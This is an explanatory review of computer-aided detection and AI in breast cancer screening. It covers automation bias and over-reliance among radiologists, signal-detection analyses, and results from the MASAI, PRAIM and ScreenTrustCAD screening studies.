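CAD spread through American clinics well before researchers had settled any of these questions. Lehman and colleagues report that radiologists used it for less than 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001. Congress required Medicare to cover CAD from about that time, and the agency that runs Medicare increased the payment in 2002. By 2008, radiologists used CAD for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population. By 2012, in the registries Lehman and colleagues studied, 83% of screening mammograms were digital images read with CAD.

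A clinic could charge for each mammogram it read with CAD, whether or not the software contributed anything. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination, and many private insurers paid more than $20. Lehman and colleagues put the national cost at over $400 million a year. That total must already include the higher private payments, because all 38.8 million mammograms performed in the United States each year would cost only about $270 million at $7 each. The Group Health Research Institute therefore cannot be right when it describes the total, in its release, as an underestimate based on Medicare's rate alone.

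By 2008, Britain had a trial comparing CAD with its standard practice. The United States was already using CAD for most older women, and payment did not depend on evidence of better results. Lehman and colleagues questioned whether insurers should keep paying extra for CAD, but said it might still shorten the search for faint calcifications, or help more if radiologists were properly trained to use it. In an editorial on their study, Fenton argued that Medicare should stop covering CAD (reported in Imaging Technology News, 2015).

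## Why readers with computer prompts miss targets or raise false alarms

By 2015 the American studies had found that, on average, CAD barely changed the number of cancers radiologists detected. Readers may have ignored the prompts, or the prompts may have helped on some images and hurt on others, so that the effects cancelled out. Researchers in London had begun to look for such opposing effects in the early 2000s by separating the images on which CAD was right from those on which it was wrong. Later experimenters tracked readers' eye movements or deliberately gave them wrong suggestions.

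These experiments point to four sources of error. Readers take a missing prompt as a sign that nothing is there, strong readers miss cancers they would have found without prompts, prompts draw attention away from the rest of the image, and readers accept wrong suggestions. Studies of practising readers support each one, although the evidence about strong readers comes from six people. The tests of remedies relied more on volunteers without medical training.

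### A missing prompt as reassurance

The London work began with a British trial of ImageChecker, the system that most of the American facilities used. Fifty film readers (30 radiologists, 15 radiographers and 5 breast clinicians) judged 180 cases, 60 of them with cancer, once with prompts and once without. The prompts did not significantly change sensitivity or specificity. But *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports that a reader's two decisions on the same case differed about 28% of the time.

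Much of that is ordinary inconsistency, since experts often change their minds on a second look. But on cancer-free cases, readers who had been unsure without CAD tended to move closer to the correct decision, "no recall", when they used it. Alberdi and colleagues suspected that readers found it reassuring when CAD marked nothing.

If so, the same reassurance should make readers more likely to miss a cancer that CAD leaves unmarked. The trial contained only about 16 cancers that CAD had missed, so the researchers assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. CAD had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, placed marks only in the wrong place on another 11, and left the other nine unmarked. Marking only the wrong place is called a miscue, and baggage researchers have studied it too. Twenty readers from the trial, who did not know that CAD would fail so often, judged the set with prompts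 and found only 52% of the cancers. To check whether the cases were simply hard, the researchers then had 19 other readers judge the set without prompts, and they found 68%.

| Type of case | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked (9) | 21% | 46% |
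| No cancer, marked (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, unmarked (18) | 94% | 88% |

On unmarked cases, the readers with CAD recalled fewer women, both with and without cancer, as one would expect if a clean printout reassured them. They also seem to have become worse at telling women with cancer from women without it. Calculated from the overall rates, d′ was 1.55 without CAD and 1.33 with it. If the readers with CAD had become more reluctant to recall women but no worse at telling the two groups apart, their sensitivity would have been about 60% at their false alarm rate of 10%. So reluctance accounts for roughly half of the 16-point difference in sensitivity.

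The main weakness is that Alberdi and colleagues could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The group with CAD did 9 points worse on correctly marked cancers, where the prompts should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but these readers may have been weaker or more cautious to begin with. Subtracting 9 points from the other gaps leaves 16 points for unmarked cancers and only 4 for miscued ones. The evidence that missing prompts cause harm is therefore much stronger than the evidence that misplaced prompts do.

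Senior readers who knew where the cancers were judged that six of them were probably invisible on the films. When the researchers excluded these six, readers with CAD still recalled only 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without CAD.

The readers may have been behaving reasonably, though. In the original trial's case sets, between one in 12 and one in four of the unmarked cases had cancer, compared with one in three in the new set. Readers who had learned from the trial that cancer was less likely when the printout had no prompts were applying a sensible lesson to a set designed to make it fail. Few seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five thought the prompts were more useful than before because there were fewer distracting ones.

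The effect would also be small in ordinary use. Each set in the original trial had about 20 cancers, of which CAD left one or two unmarked and miscued two to five. If readers lost as many of these as in the later experiment, they would miss just under one extra cancer per set, lowering sensitivity by about four percentage points. Correct prompts on other cancers could easily make up for that, so the loss could occur in routine practice without showing up in the average. It is also compatible with the results for the 107 American radiologists who read both with and without CAD, whose sensitivity was lower with it.

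Radiologists also seem to judge a machine's negative results less carefully than its positive ones. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* describes an experiment in which radiologists saw CAD's result for a mammogram, along with its false alarm rate, and estimated the probability of cancer. They took the false alarm rate into account when the result was positive, but not when it was negative. A higher false alarm rate makes both results weaker evidence, though it affects negative results less. For example, if a machine with 90% sensitivity has a false alarm rate of 10%, a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 9 and a negative result divides them by 9. If the false alarm rate is 50%, a positive result multiplies the odds by only 1.8 and a negative result divides them by 5.

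### Strong readers and hard cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the same British trial by the skill of the reader and the difficulty of the cancer. They defined difficulty as the share of the 50 readers who missed the cancer without CAD, which was zero for 18 of the 60 cancers. They measured skill as sensitivity plus specificity minus one, also without CAD, which gives 0 for a reader who guesses and 1 for a perfect reader. The readers scored from 0.37 to 0.76.

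Povyakalo and colleagues then fitted two statistical models, one for readings with CAD and one for readings without. Each model estimated how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, and the difference between the two is the estimated effect of CAD. They used a map of these differences to choose cut-off points that separated readers who seemed to benefit from CAD from readers who seemed to do worse with it, then went back to the raw data to compare the groups.

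With CAD, the 44 weaker readers' sensitivity for the 45 easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), which is less than one extra cancer per reader. The six strongest readers' sensitivity for the 15 hard cancers fell by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7), a loss of about two cancers each.

| | Sensitivity on easy cancers | Sensitivity on hard cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 44 weaker readers, without CAD | 90% | 29% |
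| Six strongest readers, without CAD | 92% | 40% |
| CAD alone | 82% | 27% |

The bottom row suggests why this could happen. CAD marked only about a quarter of the hard cancers, so most of the cancers that people missed were ones CAD missed too, an example of correlated errors. A strong reader who deferred to CAD on the hard cancers would be relying on something less accurate than their own judgment, while a weaker reader would lose little by doing so.

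This finding is uncertain, though. Without CAD, the six strongest readers were correct in 36 of 89 recorded decisions about hard cancers, and the fall with CAD amounts to about 13 fewer correct decisions. Povyakalo and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and they chose the cut-off points that showed the largest contrast in the data, so the confidence intervals are too narrow.

Chance could also have produced much of the fall. The six best performers on any one test will include some who were lucky that day, and those readers will tend to do worse next time with or without an aid. With CAD, the six found about 26% of the hard cancers, close to what the other 44 found without it. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely because readers' skill scores were only weakly related to their sensitivity, but the relationship was close to statistical significance (p = 0.08), so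 this evidence does not rule out chance. The models also estimated that the largest harm to the best reader was on cancers that CAD had marked correctly, which wrong or missing prompts would not easily explain.

Still, averages alone would not reveal an effect like this, if it exists. The researchers who ran the trial had looked for a difference between more and less able readers and reported none. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to measure skill on a separate set of images, so that luck could not affect both the grouping and the result.

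### Where readers look

A reader may miss a target by never looking at it, or by seeing it and dismissing it. Eye-tracking can help distinguish these two errors, which error counts cannot do. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) tracked the eyes of 47 people without radiology training as they searched for a target in visual noise. A simulated aid marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the harmless shapes.

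When the marks showed where a target might be, people did better overall, but they searched less of each image and missed more unmarked targets than people without the aid. In a second experiment, the target was easier to locate and the marks helped mainly to identify it. People again searched less of the image, but they missed no more unmarked targets than people without the aid. A narrower search therefore leads to more missed targets when finding the target is the difficult part, but not in every task.

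Other laboratory work has found the same problem. *The message matters* reviews this work and describes an over-reliance effect, in which people miss fewer cancers than they would unaided when CAD marks the cancers correctly, but more when CAD fails. However, most participants in these experiments were not radiologists.

In a newer eye-tracking study of mammogram readers, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly flagged nothing suspicious. The readers also fixed their eyes on these images less often and for shorter periods. This 32-point drop is somewhat larger than the 25-point drop that Alberdi and colleagues found for unmarked cancers two decades earlier with much cruder software. Better software makes such failures rarer, but there is no sign here that readers cope better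 with those that remain.

Prompts do not necessarily shorten the whole search. In the same study, readers took 34 seconds over cases with four or more prompts and 25 seconds over cases with none. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reports a similar result from British readers who searched CT scans of the bowel for polyps. With CAD, they looked at the polyps sooner but spent more time on the scans. Reading time is a poor measure of how thoroughly someone has searched, because a reader can spend extra seconds checking marked places while giving less attention to the rest.

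Some of the harm happens after the search, when readers judge what they have found. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports experiments in which people who saw an incorrect prompt were more likely to find a cancer but mistake it for a benign mass. The same laboratory did not see this effect in every experiment. Alberdi and colleagues had suspected that film readers made a similar error, noticing a doubtful sign but dismissing it because CAD had not marked it. The rules for using ImageChecker forbade dismissing a sign for that reason.

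### Accepting a wrong suggestion

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of wrong suggestions in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image is. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from a new AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

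The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by reader experience. The two right-hand columns show what those results imply under a simple model, in which a reader adopts the suggestion on some share of mammograms and uses their own judgment on the rest.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied share of suggestions adopted | Implied accuracy of own judgment |
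|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

All three groups were about equally accurate when the suggestion was right, because a correct suggestion hides differences in skill. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced readers were more than twice as accurate as the inexperienced ones, but they still got most of these mammograms wrong.

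These figures overstate how much accuracy readers lose because of a wrong suggestion, although they are often taken to measure that loss. The readers had a suggestion on every mammogram, so the 80% or so in the first column already includes the help of correct suggestions. If the model is roughly right, a wrong suggestion lowered the inexperienced readers' accuracy by about 30 points compared with reading alone, half of the apparent 60. For the very experienced readers, the drop was about 27 points.

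Whether the inexperienced readers trusted the suggestions too much is another matter. The suggestions were right on 28 of the 40 scored mammograms, or 70%. On those 40, by the rates in the table, the inexperienced readers were right about 62% of the time and the moderately experienced ones about 64%, so both groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion. The very experienced readers reached 71%. By the test given earlier, that bias means following a machine more than its accuracy justifies, Dratsch and colleagues showed that wrong suggestions have a powerful effect, but not that less experienced readers ought to have ignored more of them. (Some wrong categories do more harm than others, which a plain count of correct answers leaves out.)

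Unlike the previous experiment, the 2025 study *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers judge 20 brain scans both with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers gave the lowest rating of suspicion in 63% of readings without the marks and 23% with them. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. This partly contradicts the mammography result, because the marks had no measured effect on very experienced readers. But that group contributed only 30 readings in each condition, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

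Prompts are also linked to false alarms among professional screeners. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* covers 315 cancer cases and 861 normal ones from two British screening centres. Readers were more likely to recall cases that CAD had prompted, including normal ones, and they recalled normal cases more often when the prompts were larger. This does not prove that the prompts caused the recalls, because tissue that the software marks will often look suspicious to readers too, and they might have recalled the woman anyway.

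Readers can come to defer more to a detector over several years of routine use. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) used records of more than 100,000 scans to follow nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced AI to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

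The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking it. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled over the same period, which would make checking harder. Patient mortality did not change, but it is not sensitive enough to detect a modest rise in missed or falsely diagnosed clots. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require an independent check of which accepted findings were wrong.

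### Two opinions from the same evidence

Radiologists sometimes defer too little to computer advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz (2023) compared radiologists' judgments of chest X-rays with and without an AI system's estimated probabilities for findings. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), which re-analyses their data, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight, a tendency that Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect.

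They also found that the radiologists wrongly treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own. Both opinions come from the same X-ray, so a harmless shadow that looks like pneumonia to the radiologist may well look like pneumonia to the AI. When the two agree, the radiologist is therefore counting some of the same evidence twice.

Suppose a finding is present on 10% of X-rays, and the radiologist's reading and the AI's output each favour it by five to one. If their errors are independent, the two ratios multiply to 25 to one, and the probability of the finding rises from 10% to 74%. If they are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the combined ratio is only about 8.6 to one, and the probability is 49%. If their errors are identical, the second opinion adds nothing, and the probability is 36%. A radiologist who multiplies the ratios when the errors are correlated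 will be far too sure that the finding is present. The same mistake can make a radiologist too confident in clearing an X-ray that the AI has also cleared.

If the two observers are equally good, this error distorts only confidence. The images keep the same order from least to most suspicious, so d′ stays the same but the cut-off point is wrong. The error also reduces accuracy when one observer is better than the other. The next table assumes a reader with a d′ of 1.5, a machine with a d′ of 3 and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

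| How the reader combines the two opinions | d′ of the pair |
|---|---|
| Ignores own opinion and follows the machine | 3.00 |
| Weights each by its accuracy, as if errors were independent | 2.83 |
| Gives both the same weight | 2.60 |
| Gives own opinion double weight | 2.27 |
| Ignores the machine | 1.50 |

The first row is the best possible result in this example. At these values, the reader's opinion is equivalent to the machine's with added noise, so it contains no information that the machine lacks. A reader who weights the two opinions by accuracy makes the pair perform worse than the machine alone. That weighting would be exactly right if the errors were independent, and the reader would then improve on the machine, giving the pair a d′ of 3.35.

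Vendors commonly publish a detector's accuracy, but how often the detector and the readers make the same errors depends on who the readers are, so an organisation has to measure this with its own staff.

The finding that some radiologists neglected the AI is consistent with the finding that others accepted wrong BI-RADS categories. A reader who gives a machine any weight will sometimes follow it into an error, even if that weight is too little across all images, and an experiment that focuses mainly on the machine's errors will reveal those cases. The form of the advice also differed. Agarwal and colleagues showed probabilities, which a radiologist can partly discount, while Dratsch and colleagues showed a single category that the reader could adopt.

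### Changing how the machine gives its opinion

The software normally marks every spot whose suspicion score passes a fixed threshold, so a near-certain cancer and a borderline speck get the same mark. Graded marks show how high the score is. Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe (2017), in *Analog Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) Information Can Be More Effective Than Binary Marks*, compared the two kinds of mark in untrained people who searched artificial displays. Graded marks generally gave better results, whether targets were common or rare.

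Soft highlighting makes each region of the image more or less conspicuous according to how likely it is to contain a target, instead of drawing boxes. Kneusel and Mozer (2017), in *Improving Human-Machine Cooperative Visual Search With Soft Highlighting*, found that people performed better with it than with conventional boxes, on both artificial and natural images. Without a sharp line between marked and unmarked areas, readers may be less tempted than with boxes to treat the rest of the image as clear.

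Graded signals did not help the participants in Bartlett and McCarley's dot experiments, perhaps because they had nothing to search for. In a search, people can use a graded signal to decide where to look first, even if they are poor at combining its strength with their own opinion. Neither experiment on search tested radiologists, so graded marks and soft highlighting remain promising laboratory ideas.

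Mammography provides better evidence for prompts on request. The reader searches without marks and asks for the computer's opinion only on places that already look suspicious. Because no marks appear during the search, their absence cannot reassure the reader and false ones cannot distract. *Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (2013) compared this method with ordinary prompts and with unaided reading. The researchers scored readers by a partial area under a location ROC curve, which gives credit for a cancer only if the reader marks the right place. The average score was 0.57 unaided and 0.62 with the computer's opinion on request (P = 0.009), while ordinary prompts left it unchanged.

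The result suggests that readers needed more help judging what they had seen than finding it. But this arrangement gives up the original purpose of CAD, since the computer cannot flag a mass the reader never asks about. The arrangement would suit a task in which people usually notice the target and then misjudge it.

The approach of having readers make a first judgment before seeing the computer's marks goes back to the instructions for ImageChecker. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a study of chest X-ray reading, explains the reason for it. A radiologist who sees the marks second can first search in the usual way, whereas marks shown from the start may change where the radiologist begins searching and how they check each finding. The worry, as with Freer and Ulissey's study, is that the first search will be careless.

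*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports laboratory experiments that tested the worry that people will search lazily at first if CAD's marks come afterward. In one arrangement, participants judged the mammogram alone, then saw the marks and confirmed or changed their answer. They missed fewer cancers in total than participants who saw the marks from the start or those who could choose whether to consult CAD, and false alarms did not rise. The results did not support the worry, at least among people in a short experiment.

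However, participants missed more of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly when they judged first (11%) than when they saw the marks from the start (6%). Perhaps they were reluctant to change their first answer. Judging first also doesn't prevent readers from deferring to the computer later. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and then reconsidered them with AI output. Their reasons for changing a category were fairly evenly divided between an overlooked finding that the AI had highlighted, greater trust in the AI than in their own judgment, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

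Telling people plainly that the machine makes mistakes may also help. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* reports that changing how CAD's errors were described to participants improved detection in the laboratory. This is easy to try, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts through months of routine work, when readers form an opinion of the machine from experience.

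The value of a first judgment also depends on how often the machine misses targets. Suppose a first judgment always lowers sensitivity by 5 percentage points on the targets that the machine marks correctly, as in the laboratory experiment. If the machine marks 75% of targets, a first judgment improves overall sensitivity only if it adds more than 15 points on the other 25%. If the machine marks 90%, the first judgment has to add more than 45 points on the other 10%, which is more than the whole 32-point drop that AuntMinnie reports for missed suspicions in mammography.

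## Choosing which part of the reading the machine takes over

Screening services could not use the old CAD systems to identify mammograms that needed less attention, because the systems placed prompts on most mammograms. Deep-learning systems, which learn the signs of cancer from large collections of mammograms with known outcomes, also score each examination as a whole. Since 2021, screening services in Sweden and Germany have tested ways of using that score to decide how much human reading each examination gets.

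A shortage of readers is a large part of the motive for automating some of the reading. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* puts the UK's shortfall of clinical radiologists at 30% and cites a forecast of 40% by 2028. Prompts alone don't ease the shortage, because someone still has to read every image and then check the prompts.

### The MASAI procedure

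The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image archive randomly assigned 105,934 women either to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe how the AI-supported reading worked:

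1. Software called Transpara gives the examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its scale should put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 go to two, and the second can see what the first decided.
3. The radiologist sees the risk score but reads the images without any marks.
4. If the score is 8 or higher, the radiologist then switches on marks around suspicious places, each with a score of its own, and looks again.
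5. The radiologist passes the woman, recalls her or refers the case to a consensus meeting of two radiologists. For the 1% of examinations with the highest scores, the instruction was to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

In the control group, two radiologists read every examination and the software never analysed it. The 16 radiologists worked in both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read.

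The machine controlled only how many people read each mammogram, and people made every decision to clear or recall a woman. About 92% of the women in the AI group had one reader instead of two. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports 61,248 readings in that group, including those at consensus meetings, and 109,692 in the control group. That is 44% fewer readings with AI, but nobody measured how much time this saved.

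An interim analysis of the first 80,000 women shows how well the score sorted them.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

This table is slightly circular, because two radiologists who knew the score was 10 probably searched harder than one who knew it was 3. That can't explain much of the result, though, because in earlier studies of the same software, on mammograms that radiologists had read without it, 87% to 90% of cancers found at screening also scored 10. Only 45% of interval cancers did, so more than half of the cancers that screening misses would probably go to a single reader.

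In the MASAI trial, Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score to make use of the machine's influence on readers, which other researchers have tried to prevent. Readers who know that cancer is rare at low scores and common at high ones should recall fewer healthy women in the low group and miss fewer cancers in the high group. Signal detection theory supports this. By the rule given earlier for the best criterion, a radiologist should demand nearly 400 times stronger evidence at scores of 1 to 7 than at a score of 10, if a miss does the same harm in both groups and so does a false alarm.

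No one yet knows whether the radiologists shifted their criterion. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, that the team is now running the software on the control group's images. The team can then compare how radiologists read high- and low-scoring examinations with and without seeing the score.

### More cancers without more false alarms

| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
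|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| d′ (calculated) | 3.03 | 2.81 |

The last four rows are based on two years of follow-up, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026).

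Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with roughly one extra recall for each extra cancer, compared with 157 at the seven American facilities that adopted ImageChecker. Specificity did not change and d′ rose, so the radiologists can't simply have become more willing to recall women.

The interim analysis had found a smaller gain of 20%, which just missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the software during the trial. If the interim counts did not change later, screening found 94 cancers with AI and 59 without it among women who joined after that analysis, a gain of 57%. Chance alone could explain the difference between 20% and 57%, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

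### Did AI reduce interval cancers by 12%?

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, and its main hypothesis was that the new method would be non-inferior to double reading. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide beforehand how much worse the new method may be, then test whether they can rule out anything beyond that margin. This design makes sense when the new method has another advantage, which here is less reading. The MASAI team set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with double reading.

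Gommers and colleagues found a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper limit is below 1.20, so AI-supported screening narrowly passed. The worst plausible case is 18% more interval cancers, or about three extra for every 10,000 women screened. Deciding whether that would be acceptable in exchange for 44% less reading requires a judgement beyond the statistics.

The same interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so it does not show that AI reduced interval cancers. Two groups screened in the same way would differ by this much or more about four times in ten (p = 0.41). The press text carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) claims that AI-supported mammography "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening, which the trial did not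 establish. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is more accurate because it reports the count, 12% fewer interval cancers (82 compared with 93), but it gives readers little indication that the difference could be due to chance. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, calls the reduction nonsignificant.

If AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it, compared with 53,000 in each group of the MASAI trial.

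The press text also reports fewer interval cancers in the AI group that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or aggressive (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions, and each difference could be due to chance. Because the three categories overlap, their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate results would be.

### Early detection and overdiagnosis

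The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), unlike the fall in interval cancers. It came mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, like the control group, its sensitivity would still have been 78%.

Random assignment should have put almost the same number of cancers in each group. But by the end of follow-up, doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group, a larger gap than chance would usually produce. If all 76 extra cancers found at screening would otherwise have been diagnosed between screening rounds, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76. They fell by 11, and even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the fall would be only about 33. So most of the extra cancers would have gone undetected until the next round or longer.

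For some of these women, earlier diagnosis will mean milder treatment or a better chance of survival. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning that screening finds a cancer that would never have caused trouble. Both count as successes when sensitivity is calculated. Sensitivity reveals little about in situ cancer, nearly all of which is DCIS. Screening with AI found 68 in situ cancers and double reading found 45, yet Allegretto reports sensitivities of 90.7% and 91.8%. In situ cancers that screening misses seldom turn up between rounds, so they are rarely counted as misses.

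Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers were worth finding. Low-grade DCIS, the type most likely to be harmless, did not increase (three cases in each group), and 12 of the 21 extra DCIS cases were high-grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, against six in the control group. But 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The number of cancers larger than 20 mm was about the same (44 against 48), which is expected in the first round because earlier detection can only reduce large cancers later.

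The next screening round should therefore be more informative. If AI mainly brought diagnosis forward, women screened with it should have fewer cancers left to find, and fewer advanced ones. If the extra cancers were mostly harmless, the number of advanced cancers should barely change. Lång told Allegretto that the team plans to study this.

### PRAIM: radiologists who chose when to use the machine

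The German PRAIM study was much larger than MASAI but not randomised. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. Two radiologists still read every examination independently, and each could choose for each examination whether to use viewing software with AI from the company Vara. An examination counted in the AI group if at least one radiologist had used the software.

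Vara's software tagged the 57% of examinations it rated least suspicious as normal, and it kept a "safety net" for the 1.5% it rated most suspicious. Radiologists saw marks only if they judged one of that 1.5% unsuspicious. An alert then appeared with the suspicious place marked, and they had to confirm or change their decision.

In the AI group, radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, whereas the old CAD software placed about 730 false prompts for every cancer it marked. Eisemann and colleagues state that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them.

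Comparing the two groups is harder because some radiologists used the AI viewer to get quickly through the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software, which had better tools, for the rest. This left the AI group with fewer suspicious examinations. Eisemann and colleagues had to abandon their original analysis and reweight the data by reader pair and the machine's tag.

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Difference |
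|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 | +8% |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 | +16% |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% |

The adjustment more than doubled the gain in cancers detected and turned a clear rise in recalls into a slight fall. It may well be right, since the bias was real and several other correction methods gave similar results. Eisemann and colleagues also ran a placebo analysis, in which the estimated effect should be zero, and got 0.8%. But the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%, so considerable bias could remain. The safety-net count is better evidence that the machine helped, because it does not depend on the weighting.

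The "normal" tag could falsely reassure readers, as missing prompts seemed to do in the study by Alberdi and colleagues. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal in the AI group, and 25 among the 107,164 in the control group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 in the AI group. But the numbers are small, and women with normal tags were recalled no less often in the AI group, which is evidence against false reassurance as the cause. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, that is far fewer than the 204 found through the safety net.

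PRAIM raises a stronger worry about overdiagnosis than MASAI does. After adjustment, the rate of detected DCIS rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, while the rate for invasive cancer rose only from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. DCIS therefore made up about 60% of the extra cancers, compared with just under 30% in MASAI. Data on interval cancers will take two to three years of follow-up.

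### ScreenTrustCAD: the machine as an independent reader

*Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) reports on 55,581 women screened at the Capio Sankt Göran Hospital in Stockholm. Two radiologists and an AI system from the company Lunit each judged the women's mammograms separately. If any of the three found something suspicious, two radiologists discussed the case, now with the machine's marks in view, and decided whether to recall the woman. The study, called ScreenTrustCAD, did not use random assignment. It did not need to for its main question, because all three readers judged the same women's mammograms, so Dembrower and colleagues could work out what each arrangement of readers would have found.

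| Who made the first reading | Cancers found | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and the machine | 261 | 1,556 |
| The machine alone | 246 | 861 |
| Two radiologists and the machine | 269 | 1,716 |

Replacing one radiologist with the machine raised cancer detection by 4% and lowered recalls by 4%. With the machine as the only first reader (third row), the hospital would have found nearly as many cancers as with two radiologists and recalled about half as many women. Radiologists would still have made the final decision in every suspicious case. Adding one radiologist to the machine found 15 more cancers but led to 695 more recalls, or 46 per extra cancer.

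These counts also show how much the errors of people and machine overlap. The machine flagged 227 of the 250 cancers that the radiologists found, or 91%. If the two radiologists were about as sensitive as those in MASAI's control group, they would have missed nearly 90 cancers, and the machine's flags led to the discovery of only 19 of those. Some of the rest were no doubt invisible on the mammogram, but the radiologists also seem to have discounted the machine's flags in their discussions. They recalled 40% of the women whom at least one radiologist had flagged and under 5% of those whom only the machine had flagged. Among the women recalled, 15% of the first group and 22% of the second had cancer. Recalling more of the second group might have found more cancers, and Dembrower and colleagues likewise suspect that the discussions led them to underestimate the machine.

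ScreenTrustCAD's data cannot show whether interval cancers differ between arrangements, because every woman had all three readings. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings*, the software took over one of the two readings in routine use in 2023, and Dembrower reported more cancers and fewer recalls. Results from routine use have to be compared with those from an earlier period, when other things may have been different.

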